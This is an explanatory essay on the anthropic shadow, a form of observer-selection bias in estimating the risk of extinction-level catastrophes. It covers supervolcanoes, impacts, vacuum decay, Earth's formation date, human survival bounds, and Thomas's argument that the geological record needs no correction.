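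The arithmetic behind the figure of 5.5 is therefore correct, but the figure describes the average survivor when P is the same on every planet. It doesn't follow that an observer should multiply her own estimate by 5.5. The 9.1 percent also leaves out the geological record. Someone who knew P and Q but had never looked at any rocks should give a past eruption that probability, but anyone who has found the ash from Toba knows that the eruption happened.

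### An impact of the right size

Ćirković was originally arguing against the *rare Earth* hypothesis, which Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee put forward in a book in 2000. They held that simple life may be common in the galaxy but that complex life is rare, because it needs an unlikely combination of conditions. One of these is a rate of catastrophes low enough for life to develop beyond microbes, but high enough for mass extinctions to make room for new kinds of animals.

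The Chicxulub impact fits this description well. About 66 million years ago, an asteroid or comet between 10 and 20 kilometres wide struck what is now Mexico, causing a mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Much smaller objects hit the Earth all the time without affecting evolution. Objects hundreds of kilometres across struck early in the solar system's history, repeatedly melting the crust and possibly blowing off the atmosphere. Ćirković argues that only a narrow range of sizes in between could have led to humans living today. A smaller object might have left the dinosaurs dominant, while a larger one might have killed our ancestors too.

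Ćirković argues against concluding that the Earth was extraordinarily lucky, partly because some other intelligent species might have evolved without the impact. His main reason is that observers on any planet will find that the catastrophes in their past were the kind that allowed them to evolve, so they can't tell from their own record whether most planets have more catastrophes or fewer. He suggests looking at other planetary systems instead, such as that of the nearby star Tau Ceti. Its debris disk seems to contain about ten times as much comet and asteroid material as the solar system, although the star is about twice as old as the Sun. Any planet like Earth there probably suffers many more impacts.

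The Chicxulub example doesn't fit easily with the claim that Earth's record understates the danger. If we could not have evolved without a large impact, we were bound to find one in our past even if such impacts are very rare, and the record would exaggerate how often they happen. Ćirković makes this point himself in a footnote. The bias can go either way, depending on whether a catastrophe of a given size would have helped our evolution or prevented it. Nobody knows enough about evolution to say what size separates the two. The shadow is most plausible for events that are clearly too large or too recent for us to have evolved after them.

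### Does the danger seem to shrink towards the present?

The date of a catastrophe matters because life needs time to recover. Earth was still unsuited to intelligent life a few million years after the Chicxulub impact, but the impact didn't prevent humans from evolving 60 million years after that. Estimates of how long life takes to recover from a mass extinction run to tens of millions of years. A catastrophe that was survivable in the distant past would therefore have prevented our existence if it had happened recently. Ćirković and colleagues plot the severity of catastrophes against time and draw a line that slopes down towards the present. Events below the line are compatible with our existence, and the region above it is the anthropic shadow.

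An object 100 kilometres wide could hit Earth tomorrow, but we could not find that one had hit in the last million years, or at any time in the roughly 545 million years since animal fossils became abundant. The absence of such a crater would therefore be no evidence that objects of that size are rare. Extending a curve fitted to the craters we do find would underestimate the frequency of larger impacts.

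As a possible illustration, Ćirković and colleagues plot the sizes of known impact craters against their ages, using the 2010 edition of the Earth Impact Database. The plot contains almost no large, recent craters. They identify Chicxulub as the only clear exception and acknowledge that the ages of many craters are uncertain.

The pattern depends on very few craters. The three largest known are Vredefort in South Africa, about 2 billion years old, Sudbury in Canada, about 1.85 billion, and Chicxulub, about 66 million. That is roughly one every 670 million years. If impacts of this size happened at random at that rate, there would be about a 90 percent chance of finding none in any particular 66-million-year period, so we should expect an empty corner even without an anthropic shadow. If anything, Chicxulub is surprisingly recent, since the latest impact of this size would on average be about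 670 million years old.

Erosion makes the chart harder to interpret. Wind, water and the movement of the continents gradually destroy craters, starting with the small ones. The surviving old craters are therefore mostly big, while many recent ones are small, so the typical crater gets smaller towards the present even if the objects that hit the Earth do not. Erosion can't explain the lack of large craters from the last few million years, because those should be the easiest to find. It does mean that there were more large impacts in the past than the surviving craters show. But even if erosion has removed two out of every three craters the size of Chicxulub, there is still about a 74 percent chance of a gap of 66 million years.

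Ćirković and colleagues say that researchers need to correct for the anthropic shadow as well as for erosion and similar effects. Researchers can't separate these effects using the chart. An impact by an object 100 kilometres wide, their clearest example of something we could not find in the recent past, doesn't appear on the chart even among the oldest craters. The sloping line is inferred from what life can survive, and the craters are not evidence for or against it. The Moon keeps its craters much longer, but Ćirković and colleagues thought that too few could be dated precisely to be useful.

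### Which hazards the shadow might affect

According to Ćirković and colleagues, the shadow distorts an estimate of risk only if three conditions hold. The hazard must have been able to wipe out our species or its ancestors, there must be real uncertainty about how often it happens, and the estimate must come mainly from evidence on Earth. They name four natural hazards that meet these conditions to some degree: impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and very strong solar flares. These hazards differ mainly in how far they meet the third condition.

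| Hazard | Evidence on Earth | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | Craters left by eruptions, layers of ash, ice cores | Very little |
| Asteroids and comets | Impact craters, glass and minerals altered by the shock | Telescope surveys of objects near the Earth |
| Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts | Faint chemical traces, especially in ice | Explosions seen in other galaxies |
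| Stars or black holes passing close by | None needed | What astronomers know about the stars in our part of the galaxy |

Evidence from outside Earth's record serves the same purpose here as test firing with dummy bullets did for Wald. Telescopes find asteroids that are still in orbit, whether or not similar ones once wiped out life on some planet. Ćirković and colleagues accept that such surveys now matter more than craters for estimating the danger from impacts. They see only a faint possibility that telescopes have missed a population of dark objects detectable only by its past effects. They regard estimates of the chance of a collision with a passing star or black hole as almost free of bias.

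That leaves supervolcanoes as the best case, because we know about giant eruptions almost entirely from rocks on Earth. But Ćirković and colleagues do not estimate how far the real rate of eruptions might exceed the recorded rate. They compare the hazards only qualitatively, and their one worked figure, 5.5, comes from values of P and Q chosen for illustration. They say realistic corrections would need better models, especially of how catastrophes of different sizes change the course of evolution. The argument mostly does not apply to man-made dangers, because they have no long record to misread.

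### Toba

Toba was a natural example to choose in 2007. Ćirković and colleagues called it perhaps the only existential catastrophe that had almost happened, because the eruption might have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. This was one version of the *Toba catastrophe hypothesis*, which holds that sulphur from the volcano blocked sunlight and caused a winter of up to six years that killed most of the people then alive. EarthSky, a science news site, puts the number of survivors below 10,000. It says the DNA of people alive today supports the idea, since it shows signs of a *bottleneck*, a sharp fall in population, some time after modern humans began to spread into separate regions around 100,000 years ago.

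The evidence has turned against the hypothesis. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *The so-called Toba bottleneck didn't happen*, quotes a review by Chad Yost and colleagues, who concluded that early climate models had overestimated the eruption's sulphur dioxide by a factor of ten to a hundred and that East Africa had no volcanic winter. As genetic methods improved, the estimated date of the bottleneck moved to about 50,000 years ago. Geneticists now tend to attribute it to the small size of the groups that left Africa rather than to mass death. Hawks adds that even the Neanderthals, who lived in some of the coldest places, show no obvious decline at the time of the eruption.

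Archaeologists have also found evidence that people lived through the Toba eruption. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reports a site that was in use both before and after the ash fell. According to the University of Wollongong's *Ancient humans flourished through supervolcano eruption*, researchers found microscopic glass from Toba at two sites on the South African coast, almost 9,000 kilometres from the volcano, that people seem to have occupied continuously from 90,000 to 50,000 years ago. Commenting on another site, Shinfa-Metema in Ethiopia, the archaeologist Michael Petraglia said that the evidence contradicts the idea that humans nearly went extinct, as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *A supervolcano erupted 74,000 years ago*.

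The most detailed climate record comes from Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania, where mud settles in yearly layers. In *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) examined the mud above a layer of Toba ash about 0.3 millimetres thick. In the first dry season after the eruption, the remains of microscopic algae formed an unusually distinct band. These algae thrive when the lake's surface cools and its waters mix. The next layers show that the rains were weak, but by the third year the lake had mostly recovered. Park and colleagues estimate that the eruption cooled the region by no more than 1°C, and probably by about half a degree at most, which is within the normal range for the centuries around it. They think the eruption is unlikely to have had much effect on people in Africa.

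Evidence from one lake cannot show what happened everywhere. Park and colleagues note that parts of India where thick ash fell may have been worse off, and according to EarthSky, the eruption probably killed everyone living near the volcano. The University of Cambridge's *Early humans were sheltered from worst effects of volcanic supereruption* (2021) describes climate simulations that suggest severe disruption in many regions, though not in those where most early humans lived. But the claim that humanity nearly died out has lost its support.

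That people survived Toba is weak evidence of how dangerous it was, because we could only have found that they survived. But if the eruption had killed 99 percent of people and the rest had recovered, we would still be here, and we would expect to find abandoned sites and a genetic bottleneck at the right date. We find neither, which is evidence that Q was much higher than 0.1. Raising Q to 0.9 and leaving P at 0.5 lowers the overconfidence parameter from 5.5 to about 1.06. The argument still applies to worse eruptions. Ćirković had already written in 2007 that even if the story about Toba turned out to be wrong, giant eruptions tend to coincide with mass extinctions.

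### How Ord uses the idea in *The Precipice*

Thomas notes that the philosopher Toby Ord, in his March 2020 book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, describes the anthropic shadow as leading to a form of survivorship bias. Ord takes it as a warning about historical data but does not base his case on it. His main argument about natural dangers is that humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, which would be very unlikely if the natural risk per century were high.

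The shadow is an obvious objection to this argument. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview about the book, Robert Wiblin illustrated it by imagining thousands of planets with humans on them. However high the risk is, the survivors on the last few planets would look back and think it must be low.

Ord replied that survivors can differ in how long they have survived. If the risk were high, almost everyone who asked the question would belong to a young species, because few species would last for 2,000 centuries. The length of our history is then evidence, even if our survival alone is not. Arden Koehler, the other interviewer, objected that a younger species might not yet be clever enough to ask. Ord agreed that this complicated the argument, since the answer depends on the *reference class*, the group of observers from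 which we should count ourselves as a random draw. He said that he had not relied on any such theory in the book, but that some of its claims could be undermined if certain theories were true. The extent depends on how long a species takes to become able to ask the question, which Ord had already examined in Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*.

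## The view that the bias can be bounded with other data

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall accept that our survival is biased evidence but think they can calculate how much the bias matters. Other researchers have looked for evidence that the bias does not affect. The earliest work of this kind grew out of the worry that a particle collider might destroy the world.

### Counting cosmic-ray collisions

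Some physicists worried about *vacuum decay*, a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light. In their 1983 answer, Hut and Rees considered the survival of the Earth and the Moon, and also collisions between cosmic rays throughout our *past light cone*, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. According to Hut's summary *Vacuum Stability*, the most energetic of these collisions were about 100 million times as powerful as anything laboratories had achieved when he wrote it. A bubble of the new vacuum that started anywhere in the past light cone would already have arrived here. None has, so Hut and Rees concluded that accelerators were safe.

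Hut later extended the argument to collisions between heavy atomic nuclei. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000) updated it for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei had collided at comparable energies about 10⁴⁷ times in our past light cone. The collider would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If 10⁴⁷ collisions have not caused a decay, the chance per collision is unlikely to be much above 1 in 10⁴⁷, which puts the risk over the collider's lifetime at about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

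Jaffe and colleagues treated our existence as evidence that no decay had happened. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) say the collider's safety case had a demonstrated flaw because it neglected observer selection. They give the same reason as Ćirković and colleagues, and add that the collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed the flaw.

Survivorship bias is less of a problem for the evidence about other suggested disasters. For example, a collision might create a *strangelet*, a lump of matter made partly of strange quarks, which could convert the ordinary matter it touched. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that cosmic rays have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the surface of the Moon, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. People on Earth might have lived to see it if it had, so the Moon's survival is evidence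 about the risk in a way that the absence of vacuum decay may not be.

Physicists continued to accept Hut and Rees's inference. According to *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), no later work had cast doubt on the finding that collisions would not trigger vacuum decay. Cosmologists also use the inference to test theories of the early universe, as in *Vacuum decay constraints on the Higgs curvature coupling from inflation* (2020). If a theory predicts an average of N bubbles in our past light cone, the chance of there being none is e^(−N), so cosmologists reject theories in which N is much above 1.

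### What Earth's formation date rules out

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom wanted a limit on the rate of catastrophes that would hold even if our survival is no evidence that they are rare. They argued that nearly 4 billion years of life on Earth could not rule out even a catastrophe that sterilises the average region of space every 10,000 years.

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for a fact about our situation that could have been otherwise, and chose the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilising events were frequent, few regions would stay safe for that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier.

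Let τ (tau) be the typical interval between sterilising events. The chance that a region escapes for a time t is then e^(−t/τ), where e is about 2.718. Suppose a planet forms at time t_p after the Big Bang and takes a further time t_o to produce observers. Its region must stay safe for the whole of t_p + t_o, and the chance of that splits into two factors:

e^(−(t_p + t_o)/τ) = e^(−t_p/τ) × e^(−t_o/τ)

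Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve, but this does not matter here. The second factor is the same for planets of every formation date, so it cancels when we compare early planets with late ones. The share of observers whose planet formed at t_p is therefore proportional to

f(t_p) × e^(−t_p/τ)

where f(t_p) is the rate at which habitable planets form at that time.

Suppose, for example, that equal numbers of habitable planets form 5, 7, 9 and 11 billion years after the Big Bang, and that planets of every age are equally likely to produce observers.

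| Typical interval between sterilising events | Observers whose planet formed at 5 billion years | Observers whose planet formed at 9 or 11 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| No such events | 25% | 50% |
| 10 billion years | 33% | 40% |
| 2.5 billion years | 57% | 17% |
| 1 billion years | 86% | 2% |

Tegmark and Bostrom did this with a more realistic formation curve. On their curve, only 5 percent of observers would live on a planet as young as the Earth or younger if the interval were 2.5 billion years, so they ruled out shorter intervals at 95 percent confidence. The figure falls to 1 percent at 1.6 billion years and to 0.1 percent at 1.1 billion, so they ruled out intervals shorter than 1.1 billion years at 99.9 percent confidence.

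If sterilising events happen every 1.1 billion years on average, the chance of one in the next century is about 1 in 11 million. Tegmark and Bostrom also concluded that such an event is highly unlikely in the next billion years, but this does not follow, because the chance over that period would be about 60 percent.

Within days, the physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), denying that frequent catastrophes would make almost all civilisations arise earlier than ours. He is right about many hazards. If a hazard destroys only planets that already exist, a planet that formed late has the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so we can't infer the hazard's frequency from the formation date. The argument from formation date works only for hazards that can ruin a region before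 the planet forms, as vacuum decay would.

Kent withdrew the comment two days after posting it. In an extended version of their paper dated the day of the withdrawal, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent, among others, for spotting loopholes, and used the formation date mainly for vacuum decay. For the collapse of a planet into a black hole or strange matter, they relied on objects whose loss would not have harmed us. A collapsed planet would still pull on its neighbours, so astronomers can tell that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed. Planets that pass in front of other stars, and stars more than 10 billion years old, extend the evidence beyond the solar system. Impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts needed no new limit, because astronomers measure their frequency directly and the formation curve already allows for them. This evidence does not cover a disaster that kills everyone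 but leaves the planet habitable, or one that only human technology makes possible.

The limit on natural events also bounds the risk from colliders. Using the Brookhaven review, Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as RHIC. If nature triggers them no more than once in a billion years, RHIC's risk is at most 10⁻¹² a year.

This is far weaker than 2 × 10⁻³⁶, mostly because the ratio of 1,000 is so cautious. If we use the count of 10⁴⁷ collisions instead, an interval of 1.1 billion years implies about 12 expected decays in the universe's 13.7 billion years. The collider's lifetime risk is then at most about 2.5 × 10⁻³⁵, which is 12 times the original figure but still negligible. If the formation-date argument is sound, ignoring observer selection was a mistake, but it had very little effect on the answer.

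Ord and colleagues worry more about whether the argument is sound, because the correction depends on reasoning about typical observers and on a complicated model of planet formation. They think it reasonable to suppose that at least one in a thousand published arguments has a serious flaw. For a calculated risk as small as 10⁻¹², the chance of such a flaw matters more than the calculation.

### The ages of other habitable planets

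The argument requires only that many habitable planets formed billions of years before Earth, not that most did. Tegmark and Bostrom took their formation curve from *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life*, in which Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson modelled the history of the Milky Way. For each time and place, the model multiplies the rate of star formation by three probabilities. The first is that a star has enough heavy elements for rocky planets, but not so many that giant planets form close in and destroy them. The others are that complex life would survive nearby supernovae and that it has had time to evolve.

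Lineweaver and colleagues found that about 75 percent of the stars with complex life would be older than the Sun. But they based several of their assumptions on the Earth. They assumed that complex life takes about 4 billion years to evolve because it did so on Earth, and that a planet with twice Earth's exposure to supernovae has an even chance of keeping complex life, a choice they called somewhat arbitrary. When they dropped the time requirement and considered life of any kind, the share of stars older than the Sun fell to about 30 percent, which still leaves many planets where life could have started earlier than on ours.

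Later estimates mostly make the head start longer. In *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way* (2015), about 77 percent of the stars that might have complex life are older than the Sun, by an average of about 3 billion years. According to *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation* (2015), the solar system formed after 80 percent of the Earth-like planets that now exist. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016) puts the average age of rocky planets in the nearby universe at about 7 billion years around stars like the Sun and 8 billion around small red stars. If sterilising events were frequent, having more early planets would mean that a smaller share of observers lived on a planet that formed as late as ours, so the limit on how often they happen becomes tighter.

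The main uncertainty is the number of planets in young galaxies. *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate* (Lapi, Boco and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of habitable Earths in our past light cone at around 10¹⁸, of which a few times 10¹⁷ are older than ours. Its count of Earth-like planets, habitable or not, is ten times higher than another estimate. The paper attributes the difference partly to the other estimate's assumption that early galaxies were poorer in heavy elements, which removes many early planets. The total number of planets cancels out of Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation, but a shortage of early ones would weaken the limit.

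The limit would also be weaker if early planets were worse at producing observers, since the formula assumes that a planet's prospects do not depend on when it formed. Tegmark and Bostrom expected refinements to change their figures by a modest factor, and one refinement would make their limit stricter. The astronomer Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out to them that the number of places where a bubble could have started grows roughly as the fourth power of time, so the chance of escape falls off much faster than e^(−t/τ) for late planets. Thomas thinks this whole argument is unnecessary and gets a stricter limit of 4.5 billion years from how long our region has lasted.

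### Two hundred thousand years of *Homo sapiens*

An eruption or an asteroid could end our species without coming close to sterilising the Earth, so the risk of human extinction needs its own upper limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set one for natural hazards using only the length of time that humans have survived, which reflects every natural danger at once. This avoids adding up the risks from a list of hazards, which may leave out some that nobody has thought of.

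"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" assumes that our species has a constant natural extinction rate μ per year, so that the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). It uses 200,000 for t because the oldest fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old. At a rate of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about 1 in 14,000, μt is 13.8 and the chance of surviving this long is about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, and at one in a hundred million, survival is almost certain.

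Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore say that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The second limit is much less certain. At a rate of 1 in 87,000, a record like this one would still have a one-in-ten chance, so someone with good independent reasons to expect that rate would not have to abandon it.

A longer record gives a tighter limit.

| Starting point | Years of survival | Annual rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long | Annual rate that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
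|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Early modern fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The longest record is also the most open to survivorship bias. The genus *Homo* has included several species, and we have chosen to follow the one line of descent that did not die out. Someone who traces a family firm back through its predecessors will likewise find only businesses that stayed open.

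If the extinction rate varied, the same calculation limits its average over the period. The limits apply to the present only if natural dangers have not grown since. Humans are now more numerous and live in a much wider range of places, and a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in all of them to cause extinction, as *Extinction of the human species* points out. But modern travel could help a natural disease to spread. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would need to have made such a disease at least 14 times as dangerous for its yearly extinction risk to exceed 1 in 1,000, and 870 times on their tightest limit.

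### If observers need a long time to evolve

Koehler objected to Ord that a young species might not yet be clever enough to ask about its own survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call the stage at which it can ask this *observerhood*, and suggest defining it as the ability to collect and analyse reliable data on how long one's own species has lasted. They recalculated how well each extinction rate fits our record, given that humans reached observerhood before dying out. The result depends on how long a species takes to reach observerhood.

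The simplest model in "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" assumes that observers arise through a single chance event, equally likely every year. Even if that event would normally take billions of years, the upper limit on the yearly chance of natural extinction rises only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the stricter limit rises from 1 in 87,000 to roughly 1 in 50,000.

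The change is small because in a dangerous world, the species that reach observerhood are those that do so quickly. Suppose that species typically die out after 1,000 years and that observerhood would normally take a million years to reach. Nearly every species would die out first, and those that became observers would take about 1,000 years on average, because the slower ones would already be extinct. Very few of these observers would have a 200,000-year history.

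Two other models make it less likely that observers arise early. In one, the yearly chance of observerhood rises over time, and in the other, observerhood requires several unlikely steps in a row. With two steps, the survivors in the example would have about 2,000 years of history instead of 1,000. The bias grows with the number of steps, but it would take about 16 steps to make a 200,000-year history typical if the yearly extinction rate were 1 in 14,000. Observerhood would then have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of arising within 10,000 years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find unrealistic.

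In the fourth model, every species needs the same number of years, m, to produce observers. Any observer is therefore certain to find that their species has survived at least m years. Only the years after that count as evidence, so the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − m)). The table shows the result for a history of 200,000 years.

| Minimum time to observerhood | Years that count as evidence | One-in-ten limit on annual risk | One-in-a-million limit |
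|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 100,000 years | 100,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 150,000 years | 50,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 190,000 years | 10,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 720 |
| 200,000 years | 0 | No limit | No limit |

If the minimum equals our actual age, every extinction rate fits the record equally well and the method has nothing left to work with.

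Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model as too rigid. They consider a world with an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year and a fixed wait of 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−20), about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). They argue that anyone who takes such unlikely survival seriously should also consider that humans might have developed science unusually fast, since it seems overconfident to put the odds of that below 1 in 200 million.

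They also point out that modern behaviour appeared unevenly. Art, ornaments and finely made blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but parts of Africa have signs of art and advanced tools from as early as 164,000 years ago. This shows that one stage on the way to observerhood could come at very different times in different places. It is weaker evidence about observerhood itself, because the groups that made art early did not go on to date fossils early. The wait could also vary and still bias the limits. If almost no species could reach observerhood in less than 190,000 years, the limits would be about 20 times looser than the uncorrected limits, which Thomas argues were right all along.

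### The lifespans of other species

Other species provide a check that does not depend on how observers evolve, because we can find a species' fossils whether or not it ever developed science. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. Hominins, meaning humans and their extinct relatives, have a median span of about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps. At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would last only 14,000 years on average. Our own species might still be more fragile than its relatives, but its numbers, range and diet give no reason to think so.

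Extinction rates for mammals in general support the same conclusion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite fossil estimates as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or a yearly risk of 1 in 560,000 for a typical species. Another fossil estimate is 0.4 per million. A method based on family trees built from DNA gives only 0.023, though other researchers have criticised the method. All of these rates are well below the upper limits drawn from 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*. However, the highest rate exceeds the tightest limit, 1 in 870,000, which comes from treating the whole genus *Homo* as a single survivor, so the mammal data do not confirm that limit.

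Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their limits with the frequency of disasters. A generous count gives 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or one every 30 million. Giant eruptions are harder to reconcile with the limits. By one estimate, a volcano ejects more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material every 17,000 years, so if each such eruption killed off a species like ours, the yearly risk would be far above 1 in 87,000. Toba was the most severe eruption of the past 2 million years, but apart from eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans, the other great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. A crash in those species would not have stopped us from being here to observe it.

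## The view that Earth's record needs no correction

Tegmark and Bostrom, and later Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, took care not to rely on the bare fact that life on Earth has survived. Thomas, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that this was unnecessary. He accepts that nobody could find a fatal catastrophe in their own planet's past, but he denies that this matters for estimating risk. On the usual view of evidence, what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and whether we could easily have had different evidence does not matter in itself.

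Thomas's argument is about events that could end life on Earth but might not, such as an eruption with a 10 percent chance of doing so. Our history contains two kinds of evidence about how often they happen. Life has survived for a long time, which is more probable if the events are rare. But as Ćirković and colleagues showed, survivors tend to find fewer events in their past than we would expect from the true rate. If we take survival as given, we should therefore estimate a rate higher than the frequency in the record. Thomas says that believers in the anthropic shadow concentrate on this second effect and neglect the evidence from survival. When both are counted they cancel out, and the best estimate of the rate is the frequency in the record.

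### Ten eruptions in 110 periods

Suppose that a planet's history divides into 110 periods and that geologists find eruptions in 10 of them. They know that people have a 0.1 chance of surviving each eruption, and they want to estimate P, the chance of an eruption in any one period. The probability of this whole history, including the fact that people are still alive, is

C(110, 10) × P¹⁰ × (1 − P)¹⁰⁰ × 0.1¹⁰

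The first three factors give the chance of exactly ten eruptions. The last factor, the chance of surviving all ten, does not contain P, so it reduces the probability of the history by the same proportion whatever the eruption rate is. The expression is largest when P is 10/110, or 1/11, just as it would be if the eruptions had been harmless.

If the geologists now condition on survival, treating it as given, they have to divide the expression by the chance of surviving all 110 periods. The chance of surviving one period is 1 − P + 0.1P, or 1 − 0.9P, so the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − 0.9P)¹¹⁰. After this division, the expression is largest when P is 1/2.

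| | If P is 1/11 | If P is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 110 periods | 8 in 100,000 | 3 in 10²⁹ |
| Chance that survivors find exactly 10 eruptions | 1.6 in 10 million | 13 in 100 |
| Chance of both | 1.3 in 10¹¹ | 3.6 in 10³⁰ |

Among survivors, a record of ten eruptions favours the higher rate by more than 800,000 to 1. Survival itself favours the lower rate by about 3 × 10²⁴ to 1, but conditioning on survival discards that evidence. Together, the record and survival favour the lower rate by about 4 × 10¹⁸ to 1.

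The chance of surviving ten such eruptions is one in ten billion, whatever the eruption rate. If the geologists were unsure of the 0.1 chance of surviving each one, they should suspect that eruptions are less deadly than they had thought. That would not change their estimate of P, as long as their initial opinions about the chance of an eruption and the chance of surviving one were independent, because the two chances appear in separate factors.

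A record of this length leaves the eruption rate quite uncertain. Rates of 5 percent and 15 percent each make the history about a fifth as probable as a rate of 1/11 does, so neither is implausible. Thomas claims only that the estimate should approach the recorded frequency as the record gets longer, as it does when someone estimates a coin's bias by flipping it repeatedly.

Thomas takes the same view of events that always kill everyone. Ćirković and colleagues held that the record of such events is worthless, because every observer will find it empty. Thomas compares an empty record to a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. We should conclude that heads is very unlikely, though its chance is probably a little above zero. Similarly, if every eruption were fatal and people had survived 110 periods, any eruption rate above 2.7 percent per period would have given them less than a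 5 percent chance of surviving that long.

### The factor of 5.5 again

Ćirković and colleagues derived their factor of 5.5 from an eruption rate of 1/2 and a 0.1 chance of survival. The rate of 1/2 is 5.5 times the recorded frequency of 1/11.

Survivors with this record should not multiply its frequency by 5.5. Suppose there were enormous and equal numbers of calm planets, with a rate of 1/11, and violent planets, with a rate of 1/2. Survivors would typically find about ten eruptions in their past on violent planets and about one on calm planets. But so few violent planets would have survivors that for every one where people find ten eruptions, about 4 × 10¹⁸ calm planets would have people who find the same thing. Someone with this record is therefore almost certainly on a calm planet that has had more eruptions than usual.

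Thomas describes the error as a form of *base-rate neglect*, which means ignoring how probable something was before the latest evidence. He gives the example of a medical test that comes back negative for fewer than 1 in 100 people who have a disease, so a negative result is strong evidence that someone is healthy. But suppose that 9,990 people in a group of 10,000 have the disease, and that all ten healthy people test negative. About 100 sick people will also test negative, so most people with a negative result are sick. Similarly, the record of ten eruptions is strong evidence of a violent planet, but the fact of survival had already made a violent planet far less probable than a calm one.

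### From a supervolcano to a coin

These calculations assume that people may count their own survival as evidence in the ordinary way, which a defender of the anthropic shadow would dispute. Thomas defends the assumption with a series of imaginary cases, starting with one that resembles our own situation and removing one feature at a time until only a coin is left.

In *Supervolcano*, one person lives on Earth in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life has a known chance Q of surviving each eruption. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, wants to estimate P from the number of eruptions in the geological record. He would not exist if any of them had been fatal.

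*The Martians* removes this last feature. Jill lives on Mars, where people face no danger of extinction, and studies Earth's history. She learns everything Jack knows about its eruptions, but she would have existed even if one of them had destroyed life on Earth.

In Jill's case, the total number of people still depends on the eruptions, because a fatal one would end the human line. *Barking Dog* removes that dependence too. Jacob flips a coin many times to measure its bias while his dog Gemma watches. Each time she sees heads, there is a known chance that she barks. Heads corresponds to an eruption and barking to a fatal one, but nobody's existence depends on either. Gemma happens not to bark at all. The last case, *Ordinary Coin*, is the same but without the dog.

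Once Jacob has counted the heads, Gemma's silence does not change his estimate of the coin's bias. If he has seen ten heads and she barks at heads nine times out of ten, the chance that she stays quiet throughout is 0.1¹⁰, whether the coin is fair or heavily biased.

Supposing the coin has chance p of landing heads, Jacob should assign probability p to heads on each flip. Thomas thinks Jill should treat eruptions in the same way. This step is more controversial because eruptions, unlike Jacob's coin, affect how many people there are.

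To see why that might matter, suppose Jacob forgets everything about himself except that he is a person. He thinks the world contains either 10 people or 100, with equal probability. When he learns that he is Jacob, this favours the small world by ten to one, because he had a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob there and a 1 in 100 chance in the large one. So if a coin flip affects how many people there are, learning who he is will change the probability he gives to heads. That probability can match the coin's known chance before he learns who he is or afterwards, but not both.

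Thomas chooses to match the probabilities afterwards, because we normally know who we are and reason about coins without first working out how they might affect the world's population. He thinks it would be unfortunate if that kind of reasoning depended on a theory about people who have no idea who they are. He admits this choice will be controversial. Someone who matches the probabilities at the earlier stage may reach a different estimate for Jill, but has no obvious reason to treat Jack differently from her. That dispute is about the number of people, not Jack's inability to observe a fatal eruption.

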